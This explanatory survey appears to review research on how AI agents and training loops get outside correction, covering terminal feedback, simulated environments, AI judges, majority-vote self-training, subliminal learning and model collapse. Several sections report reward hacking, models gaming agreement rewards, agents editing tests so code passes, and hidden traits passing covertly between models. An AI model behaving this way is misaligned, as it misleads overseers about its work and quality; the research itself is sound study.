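Suppose the agent starts with odds of 4 to 1 that the file exists, and a real terminal prints contents 99% of the time if it does and 1% of the time if it doesn't. Seeing contents would multiply the odds by 99, to 396 to 1, and an error message would lower them to about 1 to 25, or 4%. A simulated terminal might print contents 95% of the time in either case, since it has no disk to read, so its output should leave the odds at 4 to 1. But an agent that mistakes it for a real terminal will still multiply by 99 when it sees contents, and become 99.7% certain. The output only repeats the agent's own assumption, but the agent takes it for a measurement, which is more persuasive than a partner's agreement.

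Even a real error message shows only that no file with that name exists in that place. The Village agents had computers of their own, and they believed the missing list was something they had lost and could recover. An error message was about as likely if the list had been lost as if it had never existed, so it had a strength of about 1 and gave them no reason to favor either theory. They needed evidence that was more likely under one theory than the other, such as a log showing that nobody had ever collected any addresses.

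### Does running the code help?

*Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) examined whether models could improve their answers to reasoning problems by reviewing them without outside feedback. The models struggled, and their performance sometimes got worse. These models are now old, and rereading can certainly help a model that is able to work out the right answer, but it adds no outside information. For code, an obvious alternative is to run the program and show the model what happened.

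*Feedback Over Form* (2026) reports that a small model, Llama 3.2 3B, solved 46.7% of the short programming problems in the HumanEval set when it worked alone, and 57.3% when it could revise its program after seeing the result of running it. On another set, MBPP, its score rose from 59.9% to 67.0%. Having a Qwen model write the first draft for Llama to revise made no measurable difference, so the gain didn't depend on bringing in a different model. A Qwen model specialised in coding gained only about four percentage points on HumanEval from running its code, which may have been due to chance.

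A second attempt can succeed for reasons unrelated to feedback. The survey *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026) notes that trying again, correcting the format and using more computing time all inflate simple before-and-after comparisons. To control for this, *Try Again, Don't Look Back* (2026) separated the effect of rereading a failed program from that of seeing the test output, and compared both with *blind resampling*, in which the model writes a new program without seeing the old one. With the same budget, blind resampling beat self-repair in small code models, plausibly because seeing a failed program makes the model more likely to repeat the mistake, much as the Village's talk of a mailing list kept the agents looking for it.

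This is bad news for error messages as a way of teaching a model, but not necessarily for running the code. Suppose a model solves a certain problem 30% of the time. Five independent attempts will include at least one correct program with a probability of

$$1 - 0.7^5 \approx 0.83$$

Someone who picks one of the five programs at random still has only a 30% chance of getting a correct one. A reliable test raises that chance to 83%. All of the improvement comes from using outside information to choose among the model's attempts, and the model has learned nothing about its mistakes.

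*Try Again, Don't Look Back* also mentions recent work with much more capable models, in which forbidding them to run any code lowered their performance only slightly. Those models presumably get most programs right at the first attempt and predict well enough how the rest will behave. If so, running code should matter most where a model's expectations are wrong, which will happen less often in ordinary coding than it did for a small Llama.

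In direct comparisons, more specific checks work better than self-critique. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* reports that when models combine several software tools, the most common failure is that one tool's output doesn't meet the requirements of the next. Automatic checks of the structure caught these mismatches more consistently than free-form criticism did, even before anything ran. The survey also describes FLARE, a system that adds a small model to mark suspicious lines of code. Its designers found that test failures were too coarse, and self-critique too general, to show the main model where to correct the code.

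### ECHO: training on what the terminal prints

The terminal can affect an agent's weights as well as its context. Developers usually train terminal agents using a form of reinforcement learning with verifiable reward (RLVR), in which an automatic check at the end of a task decides the reward. In GRPO, a common method, the model attempts the same task several times. Training then makes the commands from above-average attempts more likely and those from below-average attempts less likely.

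Training with this method wastes much of the terminal's output. An agent may read dozens of error messages and file listings during a task, but training adjusts only how it chooses commands, based on a single success or failure at the end. If every attempt in a group fails, none scores better than the group's average, and the model learns nothing. For a task that the model solves one time in twenty, all 16 attempts in a group will fail 44% of the time. Papailiopoulos and Shrivastava, two of the ECHO researchers, say the project began with the question of why training should use only the commands when every command produces a response.

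ECHO adds a second goal, which is to predict those responses:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{commands}} + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{replies}}, \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{replies}} = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t}\log p(x_t \mid x_{<t})$$

Training minimizes the total $\mathcal{L}$. $\mathcal{L}_{\text{commands}}$ is the usual GRPO objective. In the other term, $p(x_t \mid x_{<t})$ is the probability the model assigned to the token the terminal printed, given everything before it, and $n$ is the length of the terminal's replies. A token assigned a probability of 50% has a loss of 0.69, while one assigned 93% has a loss of 0.07. The weight $\lambda$ was 0.05. The method needs no additional attempts, because the replies are already in the record of each attempt, including the failed ones.

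Shrivastava and colleagues trained three models for 500 steps, once with GRPO alone and once with ECHO. The table shows the share of attempts that solved the task, first on 100 held-out tasks of the same kind as the training tasks and then on TerminalBench-2.0, a harder public test. The middle model is a version of Qwen3-8B first trained on about 15,000 demonstrations by another language model, GLM-4.6.

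| Starting model | Held-out tasks, GRPO | Held-out tasks, ECHO | TerminalBench-2.0, GRPO | TerminalBench-2.0, ECHO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 54.9% | 63.7% | 2.70% | 5.17% |
| Qwen3-8B with demonstrations | 63.5% | 73.1% | 7.64% | 7.87% |
| Qwen3-14B | 60.3% | 65.0% | 5.17% | 10.79% |

The headline claim that ECHO doubles performance on TerminalBench-2.0 is true for two of the three models but rests on small numbers. Each model made five attempts at each of the 89 tasks, or 445 in all. Successes rose from 12 to 23 for Qwen3-8B and from 23 to 48 for Qwen3-14B. For the model with demonstrations, they rose only from 34 to 35, and its chance of solving a task within three attempts fell slightly. The gains on the held-out tasks are smaller but more consistent.

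ECHO also made the models much better at predicting terminal output. Shrivastava and colleagues tested this on sessions by a larger model, Qwen3-32B, so that the agents couldn't do well just by choosing commands with predictable output. On the held-out tasks, Qwen3-8B's average loss per token fell from 0.29 to 0.07, which means the typical probability it gave to the right token rose from about 75% to 93%. GRPO alone barely changed the loss, even though it had made the model much better at the tasks. An agent can evidently learn to pass more tests without getting better at predicting what its commands will do.

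Starting from the plain Qwen3-8B, without demonstrations from another model, ECHO scored 63.7% on the held-out tasks, about the same as the 63.5% GRPO scored after training on demonstrations from GLM-4.6. On TerminalBench-2.0, ECHO closed only half of the gap to GRPO with demonstrations. Shrivastava and colleagues suggest that the demonstrations still help with strategy, such as how to divide up a task and when to stop.

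They also tried training with no reward. Starting from their best 8B model, they switched off the tests and trained it for another 100 steps only to predict the computer's replies. Success rose by 3.8 percentage points on the held-out tasks. On less familiar tasks, they had to discard attempts with malformed commands. Success there rose by 10.0 points on a set of Python tasks and by 5.2 on a mixed set, but fell by 3.9 on a third set, where the output was less closely tied to the commands that would have solved the task. These are the best results reached during training, so they somewhat overstate the gains. Still, the only new information in these runs came from the computer's replies.

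The agent decides which commands those replies respond to, and this is a weakness. When the researchers raised $\lambda$ to 0.2, some runs collapsed into commands whose output was easy to predict and no longer useful. An agent that repeatedly runs `echo hello`, for example, will predict the output correctly every time. The terminal's replies were still as independent as before, but the agent had stopped running commands whose output it might predict incorrectly.

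### Questions a terminal leaves open

An agent can use a command line to check whether a program runs, how large a file is, or whether a server responds, but not whether the agent is pursuing the right goal. A program that sends 93 invitations may run perfectly even if the party is a bad idea. The agent can fetch a web page to check a historical claim, but this only confirms what the page says, and the page could be wrong or written by another model. Claims about values can't be tested on a command line, so two instances that declare that all is one won't get an error message.

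Tests expand what can be checked at a terminal because they specify what a program should do, but someone has to write them. Suppose a model believes that every fourth year is a leap year. It writes a function that gives February 1900 29 days, and a test that expects 29. The computer runs both and the test passes, although February 1900 had 28 days. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* notes this problem in its discussion of CoSPlay, a system in which models write their own tests. Such tests are often wrong in the same way as the code the model wrote with them, which is a case of shared error.

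A wrong test can also damage a correct program. If the function had correctly returned 28, the test would have failed, and the model might have changed the function to return 29. Dong (2026) evaluated *ExeCRE*, an alternative to ordinary tests, using GPT-5.2 on LiveCodeBench, a set of difficult programming problems. A typical self-correction method gave misleading feedback on programs that were already correct in 113.2 cases on average, compared with 14.0 for ExeCRE.

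ExeCRE runs the candidate programs on many random inputs and estimates which programs are reliable based on how their outputs agree. It uses the Dawid–Skene model, a statistical method for judging several raters when nobody knows the right answers. In its basic form, the method assumes that the raters err independently. If most of the candidates contain the same mistake about leap years, they will agree on the wrong answer, 29 days. Although the outputs come from real execution, ExeCRE still relies on agreement among programs to decide which output is right.

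In *ExecCritic* (2026), an independent process writes the test, and the agent cannot change it while repairing its program. This prevents the agent from adjusting the test until its program passes, but a faulty test also stays faulty. If the agent could revise the test, the test might improve, but the revisions would also change what the program must do to pass. *ExecCritic* therefore uses the benchmark's official evaluation for the final judgment.

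A different problem is that false notes persist as reliably as true ones. *Endless Terminals* (2026) describes a common arrangement in which one virtual computer stays on throughout a task and keeps its files, settings and running programs between commands. An accurate list of the computer's files would have included the empty one that Claude Sonnet 3.7 made for o3's invented mailing list. When agents read their own logs and notes through a real terminal, they see exactly what was saved, but it may still be false.

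The table compares five possible checks on an agent's beliefs.

| | Independent of expectations | Effects persist | Actions can fail | Questions covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated terminal | No | Only within the context | Only if the model writes an error | Any, but without evidence |
| Real terminal | Yes, except for text that agents saved | Yes | Yes | The state of the computer and what its programs do |
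| Test suite | Only if its author is independent | Yes, if agents can't edit it | Yes | The cases its author thought of |
| Shared notes | No | Yes | Rarely | Whatever the agents wrote about |
| Physical measurement | Yes, apart from faults in the instrument | Yes | Yes | The quantity measured |

A physical measurement has the strongest claim to being independent of the agents, but it usually reaches an agent as a number in a file. If agents can edit the file, the reading is no safer than a shared note. How much an agent can learn from a measurement is therefore limited by the least reliable step between the event and the agent's context.

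### When models stand in for the computer

Real computers are slow and expensive to run by the thousand, so researchers have begun to train agents in environments that language models simulate. This puts the arrangement of the Infinite Backrooms to practical use. In *Simulating Environments with Reasoning Models for Agent Training* (2025), models make up the replies of software tools without access to the tools. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) trains a model specifically to act as a terminal. Its prompt lists the software and disk space of an imaginary Linux computer and includes instructions to give the exact output of each command.

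*SWE-World* (2026) uses a real but simple system to handle commands that list, read or edit files, so opening a missing file should still produce a real error. A model predicts what would happen if the agent ran its code. When the agent has finished, another model writes the test report and decides whether the agent succeeded. If the agent's program contains a mistake that the models also miss, the simulated tests will pass.

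Liu, Hui and colleagues (2026), in *EnvSimBench*, measured how accurate such simulators are. They took 400 actions from 167 small software environments, such as a system for managing investment funds. For each action $a$, they gave the model the exact state $s$ of the environment and the program code $c$ that would carry out the action. The model $f$ had to predict both the reply $\hat{o}$ and the list of changes $\hat{\Delta}$:

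$$(\hat{o}, \hat{\Delta}) = f(s, a, c), \qquad \hat{s}' = \text{Apply}(s, \hat{\Delta})$$

Here $\hat{s}'$ is the predicted new state. A real program had already carried out each action, so the researchers could check the prediction exactly. The table shows the results for DeepSeek-V3.2, one of seven large models they tested.

| Changes caused by the action | Reply correct | New state correct |
|---|---|---|
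| None | 84% | 100% |
| 1–2 | 80% | 22% |
| 3–6 | 76.5% | 8.5% |
| 7–12 | 26% | 4% |

All seven models were nearly perfect at recognising when nothing should change, but their accuracy dropped sharply when something should. A reply could also be right when the state was wrong, which is a serious problem for agents. With one or two changes, DeepSeek gave the right reply in 80% of cases and the right state in 22%, so in at least 58% of cases the reply was right and the state wrong. An agent would have received a normal confirmation of a sale while the simulator's record of the fund was wrong, and nothing in the conversation would have revealed the error.

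The test is strict in that a prediction counts as wrong if a single detail differs, and some details, such as the time on the clock, may be impossible to work out from the information provided. The models also answered without extended reasoning. But the test is easier than simulating a long session in one way, because it supplies the true state before every action. In a long session, the simulator would have to build on its own earlier predictions. Even if it were right 95% of the time at each step, and its errors were independent, its record would be correct after 20 steps only 36% of the time.

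Specialised training reduces the problem. Liu and colleagues trained a simulator with only 4 billion parameters, and it predicted the new state more accurately than any of the seven large models. When they used it to help build training environments, the share of usable environments rose by 6.8% and costs fell by more than 90%.

Liu and colleagues measured simulators' errors, but not how those errors affect the agents that train in them. The evidence on that effect is mixed. The survey *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026) describes *hallucination drift* as a recurring failure, in which an agent in training tries things that the simulator never encountered in its own training, and the simulator's replies then depart further and further from those of any real system. But the survey also reports that on OfficeBench, a test of office tasks, agents that trained with a simulator did better than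 agents that trained with the real software. The same model both simulated the software and calculated the rewards.

The survey's explanation is that real environments are noisy, while a simulator responds more consistently. This is compatible with the limit on closed training loops. A simulator's weights contain a lot of correct information about ordinary office software, and an agent can learn it through practice. But the agent can't learn from the simulator how a particular computer behaves when that behavior differs from the simulator's predictions. A simulator should therefore work best for familiar software and worst for the unexpected behavior that makes a real terminal useful.

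*WoVR* (2026) shows a learned simulator predicting, frame by frame, a successful grasp for a movement that fails on the real robot. Training on the simulation alone would have rewarded that movement. *WoVR* still uses simulation but restricts how training relies on it, and reports higher success rates on several real robots.

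## Training on a model's judgements and text instead of a human's

Simulated computers replace one source of correction in training. Developers also use models instead of people to rate outputs or write the text that other models learn from. A biased rater can change a model within a single training run, while model-written text usually affects models over several generations.

### What the penalty in RLHF holds in place

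In its common form, RLHF looks for the model $\pi$ that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D,\;y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big[\pi(y\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\big]$$

Here $x$ is a prompt from a collection $D$, $y$ is an output, and $\pi(y\mid x)$ is the probability that the model in training produces $y$ in response to $x$. The first term is the average score $r$ that the reward model gives to the outputs. The reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is usually a copy of the model from before this stage of training. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the two models' probabilities differ:

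$$\mathrm{KL}[\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}] = \sum_y \pi(y\mid x)\,\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

It is zero when they are identical. The number $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty for departing from the reference. It is the same quantity as $c$ in the example of agreeable answers, and is unrelated to the majority force.

*Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), by Rafailov and colleagues, derives the solution:

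$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}, \qquad Z(x)=\sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

$Z(x)$ only makes the probabilities add up to 1. For each prompt, the objective equals $\beta\log Z(x) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}[\pi\,\|\,\pi^*]$. The first term doesn't depend on the model in training, and the second reaches its maximum, zero, when $\pi$ equals $\pi^*$. When it does, each output's probability is its old probability multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with its score. Physicists have long used this formula as the Boltzmann distribution, and according to *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026), language model researchers largely rediscovered it.

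If an AI judge supplies the score and overrates a confident tone by 0.2, training with $\beta = 1$ multiplies the odds of that tone by $e^{0.2}$, or 1.22. A model that used to sound confident in 10% of its replies will now do so in 12%. Repeating the training with the same judge and reference gives 12% again, because the solution depends only on those two.

Many training schemes run in rounds, however, and use each trained model as the next reference. The factors then multiply, and after $n$ rounds

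$$\pi_n(y\mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_0(y\mid x)\,e^{\,n\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

After ten rounds the odds have risen by a factor of $e^2$, or 7.4, and the model sounds confident in 45% of its replies, even though the judge's bias hasn't changed. Ten rounds with a moving reference and $\beta = 1$ have the same ideal result as a single round with $\beta = 0.1$, so the penalty is effectively a tenth as strong. Real quality compounds in the same way if the judge recognises it, so developers have good reason to move the reference.

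A compromise is to penalise distance from both the previous model and the original one. *Investigating Regularization of Self-Play Language Models* (2024) tries this for self-play training, where it amounts to using a blend of the two models as the reference. If the previous model has a share $g$ of the penalty, the trait's log-odds, measured from their original level, follow

$$\ell_{t+1} = g\,\ell_t + 0.2$$

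This is the loop-gain rule again, with the judge's bias as the push. A fixed reference has a gain of 0 and a fully moving one has a gain of 1. With $g = 0.8$, the lean settles at 1, so the odds never rise by more than a factor of $e$, about 2.7. (All of these figures describe the ideal end of training, and real runs usually stop short of it.)

### Where people remain when a model does the rating

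All of the main designs for "AI feedback" still use some human input, despite the name, but people often provide it much earlier and in a more compressed form.

*Constitutional AI*, which Bai and colleagues at Anthropic introduced in 2022, starts from a list of principles. A model answers a prompt designed to elicit something harmful, criticises its answer using one of the principles, and rewrites it. Developers train the model on the rewrites. In the next stage, a model reads pairs of answers and picks the one that better fits a principle, and a reward model learns from these choices. People wrote the principles and, in the original work, made all the comparisons for helpfulness, so the AI judged only harmlessness. A badly worded principle can do more damage than a careless rater because each principle affects a very large number of comparisons.

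*RLAIF*, reinforcement learning from AI feedback, is the general name for RLHF with an AI judge instead of human raters. Lee and colleagues at Google tested it in 2023 on summaries, among other tasks. People preferred the RLAIF model's summaries to those of a model without this training in 71% of comparisons, against 73% for ordinary RLHF. The AI judge did nearly as well as human raters here, but people wrote its instructions, it learned what makes a good summary from human text, and people made the comparisons behind the 71% figure.

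In a *self-rewarding model*, the same model generates answers and judges them. Yuan and colleagues (2024) had Llama 2 70B write several answers to each prompt, score them out of five, and train on pairs of its best and worst answers. Two rounds raised its win rate against GPT-4 Turbo from 9.9% to 20.4%. However, GPT-4 judged those comparisons, and AI judges tend to favour longer answers. The model's answers more than doubled in length over the two rounds. People wrote the seed examples and the scoring instructions, but the rounds themselves used no new human judgements.

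This design has an additional risk because the judge changes along with the generator. If each round of training also increases the judge's preference for a confident tone by a fifth, starting from 0.2, the odds of that tone rise by a factor of about 180 after ten rounds, compared with 7.4 if the preference stays fixed. A confident tone that began in 10% of replies would then appear in 95%.

*Absolute Zero* (Zhao and colleagues, 2025) trains one model without human-written problems. The model invents small Python puzzles, such as working out what a program will print, and then tries to solve them. The Python interpreter, like a real terminal, checks whether each puzzle is valid and each solution is right. The model gets no reward for inventing puzzles that it always solves or never solves, which keeps the puzzles at a useful difficulty. People still wrote the base model's training text, chose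 the types of puzzle, and designed the rewards.

Absolute Zero shows that a training loop can run without people and still take in outside information, because the model can't change what Python prints by asserting something else. In self-rewarding training, people supplied examples at the start, but no outside information entered the loop after that.

### Judges that like their own work

A judge's tendency to overrate text like its own would explain the 0.2 in the example. Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) had models compare summaries from several sources, and the models tended to favour their own. Fine-tuning that made a model better at recognising its own summaries also strengthened the preference. Wataoka and colleagues (2024) suggest a simpler explanation, that judges give high marks to text they find predictable, whoever wrote it. A model usually finds its own text predictable, and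 text by closely related models too, so replacing the judge with one of them may not help much.

A model that prefers its own answers is not biased if those answers are better. Chen and colleagues (2025) accounted for this in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* by using mathematics, factual questions and code, where the right answer is known. Stronger models preferred their own answers mostly because those answers were right. But when a stronger model was wrong, it was more likely than a weaker one to prefer its own answer to a correct one. Having the judge reason at length first reduced the problem. A good judge is therefore most likely to misdirect training on the questions it gets wrong, which are also the questions where training could help most.

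A model judge's scores can rise without any improvement that people notice. In *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (2024), Pan and colleagues had one instance of a model repeatedly edit an essay while another scored it and suggested changes. The judge's scores kept rising while people's ratings levelled off or fell. No model was being trained, so this is a conversation loop, and the gap between the scores and the ratings came from the context alone. Its size depended partly on how much of the conversation history the editor and judge shared.

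Training can build the same gap between reward and quality into a model's weights. *Reinforcement Learning-based Semi-supervised Knowledge Distillation with LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) describes training Galactica-125M, a very small model, on school mathematics without checking against true answers. Some runs, but not all, earned high rewards for low-quality reasoning.

### Training on the majority answer

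A developer can also use a model's most common answer to judge its attempts, without knowing the right answer. The developer samples many attempts at a question, takes the most common final answer as the label, and rewards every attempt that agrees with it. This method relies on the observation that a model's most common answer is right more often than a single attempt is.

Suppose that on easy questions a model gives the right answer half the time and scatters its mistakes, while on hard ones it gives the right answer 30% of the time and one particular wrong answer 45% of the time. If it trains on the same questions for long enough, it will end up giving its most common answer to each question almost 100% of the time, as *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves for the idealised case. Accuracy therefore approaches 100% on easy questions and 0% on hard ones. With equal numbers of each,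 overall accuracy rises from 40% to 50%. If four fifths of the questions are hard, it falls from 34% to 20%.

In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025), Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues tried this with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, taking 32 attempts at each problem. They trained it separately on three sets of mathematics problems and tested it on others. On two of the sets, accuracy matched that of training on the true answers. On the third, DAPO, which has about 17,000 problems, accuracy kept pace at first, peaked after 400 to 600 steps at 75% of what training on the true answers eventually achieved, and then collapsed. Accuracy also collapsed when they trained on one of the first two sets for more than two passes.

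Shafayat and colleagues found that the collapsed model wrote an almost random string of tokens and then the same final answer, nearly regardless of the question. This strategy maximizes a reward that counts only agreement. The reward the model gave itself and its KL divergence from the original model both jumped just as accuracy fell. Reinforcing wrong majority answers would not by itself cause such a collapse, since the model would also keep its correct ones.

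The penalty should have prevented the collapse, but its coefficient of 0.001 was too small. With a reward of 1 for agreeing, the optimal solution multiplies the odds of agreement by $e^{1000}$. In practice, only the limited length of training kept the model near its starting point, and stopping early did avoid the collapse. But the developer needs a small set of problems with true answers to know when to stop, so the method still depends on outside information.

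*When Self-Belief Misleads* (2026) compared training on true answers, on majority answers, and on majority answers with the wrong ones masked out. Training on all the majority answers helped briefly, but then accuracy fell fast, after a steady decline in how often the majority was right. Masking the wrong answers kept training stable. This points clearly to wrong majority answers as the main cause of the fall, but masking can't serve as a remedy because it requires knowing the right answers.

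*Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that the share of wrong majorities rises sharply on harder questions, as the example predicts. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a small Qwen model trained on competition problems so hard for it that the majority was almost never right. Agreement among its attempts climbed towards 100% while accuracy went to zero. Sampling 64 attempts instead of 16 made training steadier on an easier set, but more attempts only measure the majority more precisely and can't correct it when it's wrong.

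A model that learns the right answers also becomes more consistent, so rising agreement alone is not a sign of trouble. How fast agreement rises is more informative. *From the Inside Out* (2026) found that, on one set of competition problems, agreement rose much faster when training used majority labels than when it used true ones.

The early gains are also somewhat suspect. In *Spurious Rewards* (2025), Shao and colleagues trained the same Qwen2.5-Math-7B and measured its gain on a standard set of problems. Rewards based on the true answers added 29.1 percentage points, rewards based on the model's majority answers added 27.1, and random rewards added 21.4. Random rewards did little for models from other families. Much of Qwen's gain from majority answers therefore probably came from an existing skill that almost any training of this kind brings out, and the result may not carry over to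 other models.

### Why an automatic check breaks the loop

Suppose 20 of 32 attempts give the same wrong answer, 4 give the right one, and 8 give others. Majority training rewards the 20 matching attempts, while RLVR checks answers automatically and rewards the 4 correct ones. RLVR never rewards the mistake, however strongly the model comes to favour it, and rewarding correct attempts makes the mistake less likely. If all 32 attempts are wrong, RLVR at least reinforces none of them.

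In the formula, the score $r$ doesn't depend on $\pi$. A moving reference then does no harm if the checker is perfect, because only correctness compounds. But a test that accepts some wrong programs overrates them in every round, as a biased judge would, and their advantage grows in the same way.

A vote can also include a checker. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* gives verified answers more weight in the majority vote, so a few of them can outweigh a more common wrong answer. But as Shafayat and colleagues point out, most checkers depend on human design, and they exist mainly for mathematics, code and similar tasks. An essay or a piece of advice may contain nothing that a checker can run. Checking the final answer also does not constrain the wording that leads up to it.

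### From conversation logs to Truth Terminal

Text that models write can influence later models without any judge. Truth Terminal, a bot that Andy Ayrey trained on logs from the Infinite Backrooms, is an early public case. According to CIP, it is an open Llama model with 70 billion parameters that Ayrey fine-tuned through conversations with a modified Claude Opus. *truth terminal a reconstruction of events* reports that the training text was about 500 of the most bizarre conversations and a paper on AI-generated religions that Ayrey had drafted with the help of another Claude instance.

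The outline is well supported, but the details come from a secondary account that has already needed one correction. In that account, the model is Llama 3.1, which Meta released in late July 2024, after Truth Terminal had begun posting on X. Either the version is wrong or Ayrey later retrained the bot on a newer model.

If the figure of 500 is right, Ayrey picked about one in 18 of the 9,000 conversations that the Pirate Wires article counts. He picked them for their strangeness, so the loop was not closed. His taste favoured exceptions over whatever the Claude instances wrote most often, which would have made up more of an unfiltered sample.

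People also stayed involved after training. CIP describes the bot's autonomy to post on X as limited, and Ayrey told the Daily Dot that he held the account's log-ins. But the site also published Truth Terminal's own conversations, including one in which it lists recursive self-improvement first among its goals. Anyone who trained a new model on the whole collection would be training it partly on the output of a model that the collection had helped to make.

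Ayrey has called the project "a study in memetic contagion", in a post that Know Your Meme reproduces. The project shows that one model's unsupervised talk can be used to train another. But nobody can tell how much of the bot's behaviour came from the logs without comparing it with the same Llama before training, given the same prompts and the same selection of posts.

### Traits that pass through unrelated text

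The Backrooms logs were full of the ideas that Truth Terminal went on to post about, so a reader could have seen the influence coming. *Subliminal learning*, which Cloud and colleagues described in 2025, works through text that seems to have nothing to do with the trait. The set-up has four steps:

1. A teacher model receives an instruction such as "You love owls".
2. It continues lists of random-looking numbers.
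3. A filter discards every reply that contains anything but numbers in the right format.
4. A student, which starts from the same base model and never sees the instruction, trains on what is left.

When someone then asks the student for its favourite animal, it often names the owl. For GPT-4.1 nano, the rate rose from 12% to over 60%.

Cloud and colleagues give a theoretical reason why a shared starting point matters, and a simplified version is short. Let both models start from weights $\theta_0$, and let the teacher's weights differ from them by a small change $\Delta_T$. If $J$ describes how the model's outputs on some input respond to small changes in its weights, the teacher's outputs differ from the original ones by about $J\Delta_T$. One small step of training the student to imitate them changes its weights by $\Delta_S = \eta\,J^{\top}J\,\Delta_T$, where $\eta$ is the size of the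 step. Then

$$\Delta_T\cdot\Delta_S = \eta\,\|J\Delta_T\|^2 \;\ge\; 0$$

On any input, including numbers, the student moves towards the teacher or stays where it is. A student with different starting weights has a different $J$, so the sign is no longer fixed and the student could move away from the teacher. The argument shows that subliminal learning is possible, but not how far the student moves or whether it acquires the particular trait.

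Two findings suggest what carries the trait. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) summarises earlier work that traced the transfer to a few positions in the text where teachers with different traits would have chosen different tokens. Masking those positions mostly removed the transfer. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) replaced the teacher's numbers with random draws that kept only how often each number occurred. The effect retained 40–92% of its size in small Pythia models and 5–36% in OLMo models, so a trait such as a fondness for elephants can apparently change how often a model writes particular numbers.

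Tang and colleagues also tested whether the effect depends on a shared base. The table gives the share of students that ended up with a stronger preference for the animal than any student in a control group, and the median rise among those students. By chance, that share would seldom exceed about 4%.

| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Typical rise, percentage points |
|---|---|---|
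| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same starting weights, different order of training data | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different starting weights, same order | 16% | 1.9 |
| Different in both | 19% | 0.8 |
| One Pythia model, one OLMo model | 14% | 2.5 |

So preferences can transfer between models that don't share a base, but the effect is usually slight. This evidence comes from models with as few as 160 million parameters. In larger ones, *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) found that preferences for cats, dogs or tigers didn't transfer between OLMo and Qwen in either direction. A Claude model's hidden preferences are therefore unlikely to have reached Truth Terminal this way. Transfer is more likely between successive versions of one company's model, since they may well share a base.

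Researchers disagree about how robust the effect is. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, attribute it to low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which trains a small add-on instead of all the model's weights. The effect disappeared when they trained the full model, and it depended on context. A Qwen student that had acquired a preference for wolves named them 50.4% of the time with the system prompt used in training and 12.9% with no system prompt, compared with 8.9% before training.

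Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, dispute the explanation. They tuned the learning rate separately for each size of add-on and found that the smallest transferred most. With 25,800 number sequences, a student with the smallest add-on named the cat 87% of the time, compared with 3% for a fully trained student. But students with larger add-ons also acquired the trait once the researchers penalised large changes to the weights or supplied more data. Tang and colleagues also found transfer with full training in a small Pythia model. LoRA is therefore one of several constraints that strengthen the effect, and training without it does not guarantee safety. Questions that ask for a one-word answer can also miss the trait. Many of the student models in Feng's study gave "Qwen" as their favourite animal but kept bringing up the teacher's animal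 in stories.

Feng and colleagues also examined a case where a model writes nothing and only selects. In *logit-linear selection*, the teacher goes through an existing set of preference pairs, each with a preferred response $r^+$ and a rejected response $r^-$ to a prompt $p$, and gives each pair the weight

$$w = \log\frac{\pi(r^+\mid p,s)}{\pi(r^-\mid p,s)} - \log\frac{\pi(r^+\mid p)}{\pi(r^-\mid p)}$$

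where $s$ is an instruction such as "You love owls". A high weight means that the instruction makes the teacher favour the preferred response more than it otherwise would. A student that trains only on high-weight pairs can pick up the bias, even when people wrote the responses. Human text is thus no protection if a biased model chooses which of it to use.

Here a larger $\beta$ made the bias transfer more strongly, whereas in the formula it weakens a judge's bias. The formula gives the ideal response to a known reward, but this student has to find a change that fits a limited set of pairs. Feng and colleagues suggest that a strong penalty favours the simplest change, and a general love of owls may be simpler than hundreds of separate adjustments. This explanation is still a hypothesis, but the result means that a strong penalty can't be relied on to keep hidden traits out.

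In subliminal learning, a student model picks up a trait that someone has put into its teacher. None of these experiments ran for many rounds to see whether the trait would grow stronger.

### Refitting a model to its own samples

*Model collapse* is the gradual deterioration of models that train on earlier models' output. The simplest example needs only a normal distribution, the bell curve with a mean and a variance. Draw 100 samples from it, fit a new normal distribution to them, draw 100 samples from that one, and so on. Fitting by maximum likelihood means choosing the curve that makes the samples as probable as possible, and it sets the variance to the average squared distance from the samples' own mean. This comes out slightly too small on average, because the samples lie closer to their own mean than to the true one:

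$$\mathbb{E}\big[\sigma^2_{t+1}\mid\sigma^2_t\big] = \Big(1-\frac{1}{100}\Big)\sigma^2_t, \qquad 0.99^{100}\approx 0.37$$

After 100 rounds, the expected variance is 37% of the original. The median is only about 13%, because a few runs keep much more of their variance by chance and raise the average.

Correcting the variance estimator doesn't prevent collapse. In *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training*, Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally (2024) divide by 99 instead of 100, which makes the variance a martingale, so its expected value stays constant. The variance still eventually goes to zero in every run, because random errors multiply from round to round and nothing pushes a small variance back up. After 100 rounds, the median variance is 36% of its starting value. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) reaches the same conclusion for a distribution whose mean is known.

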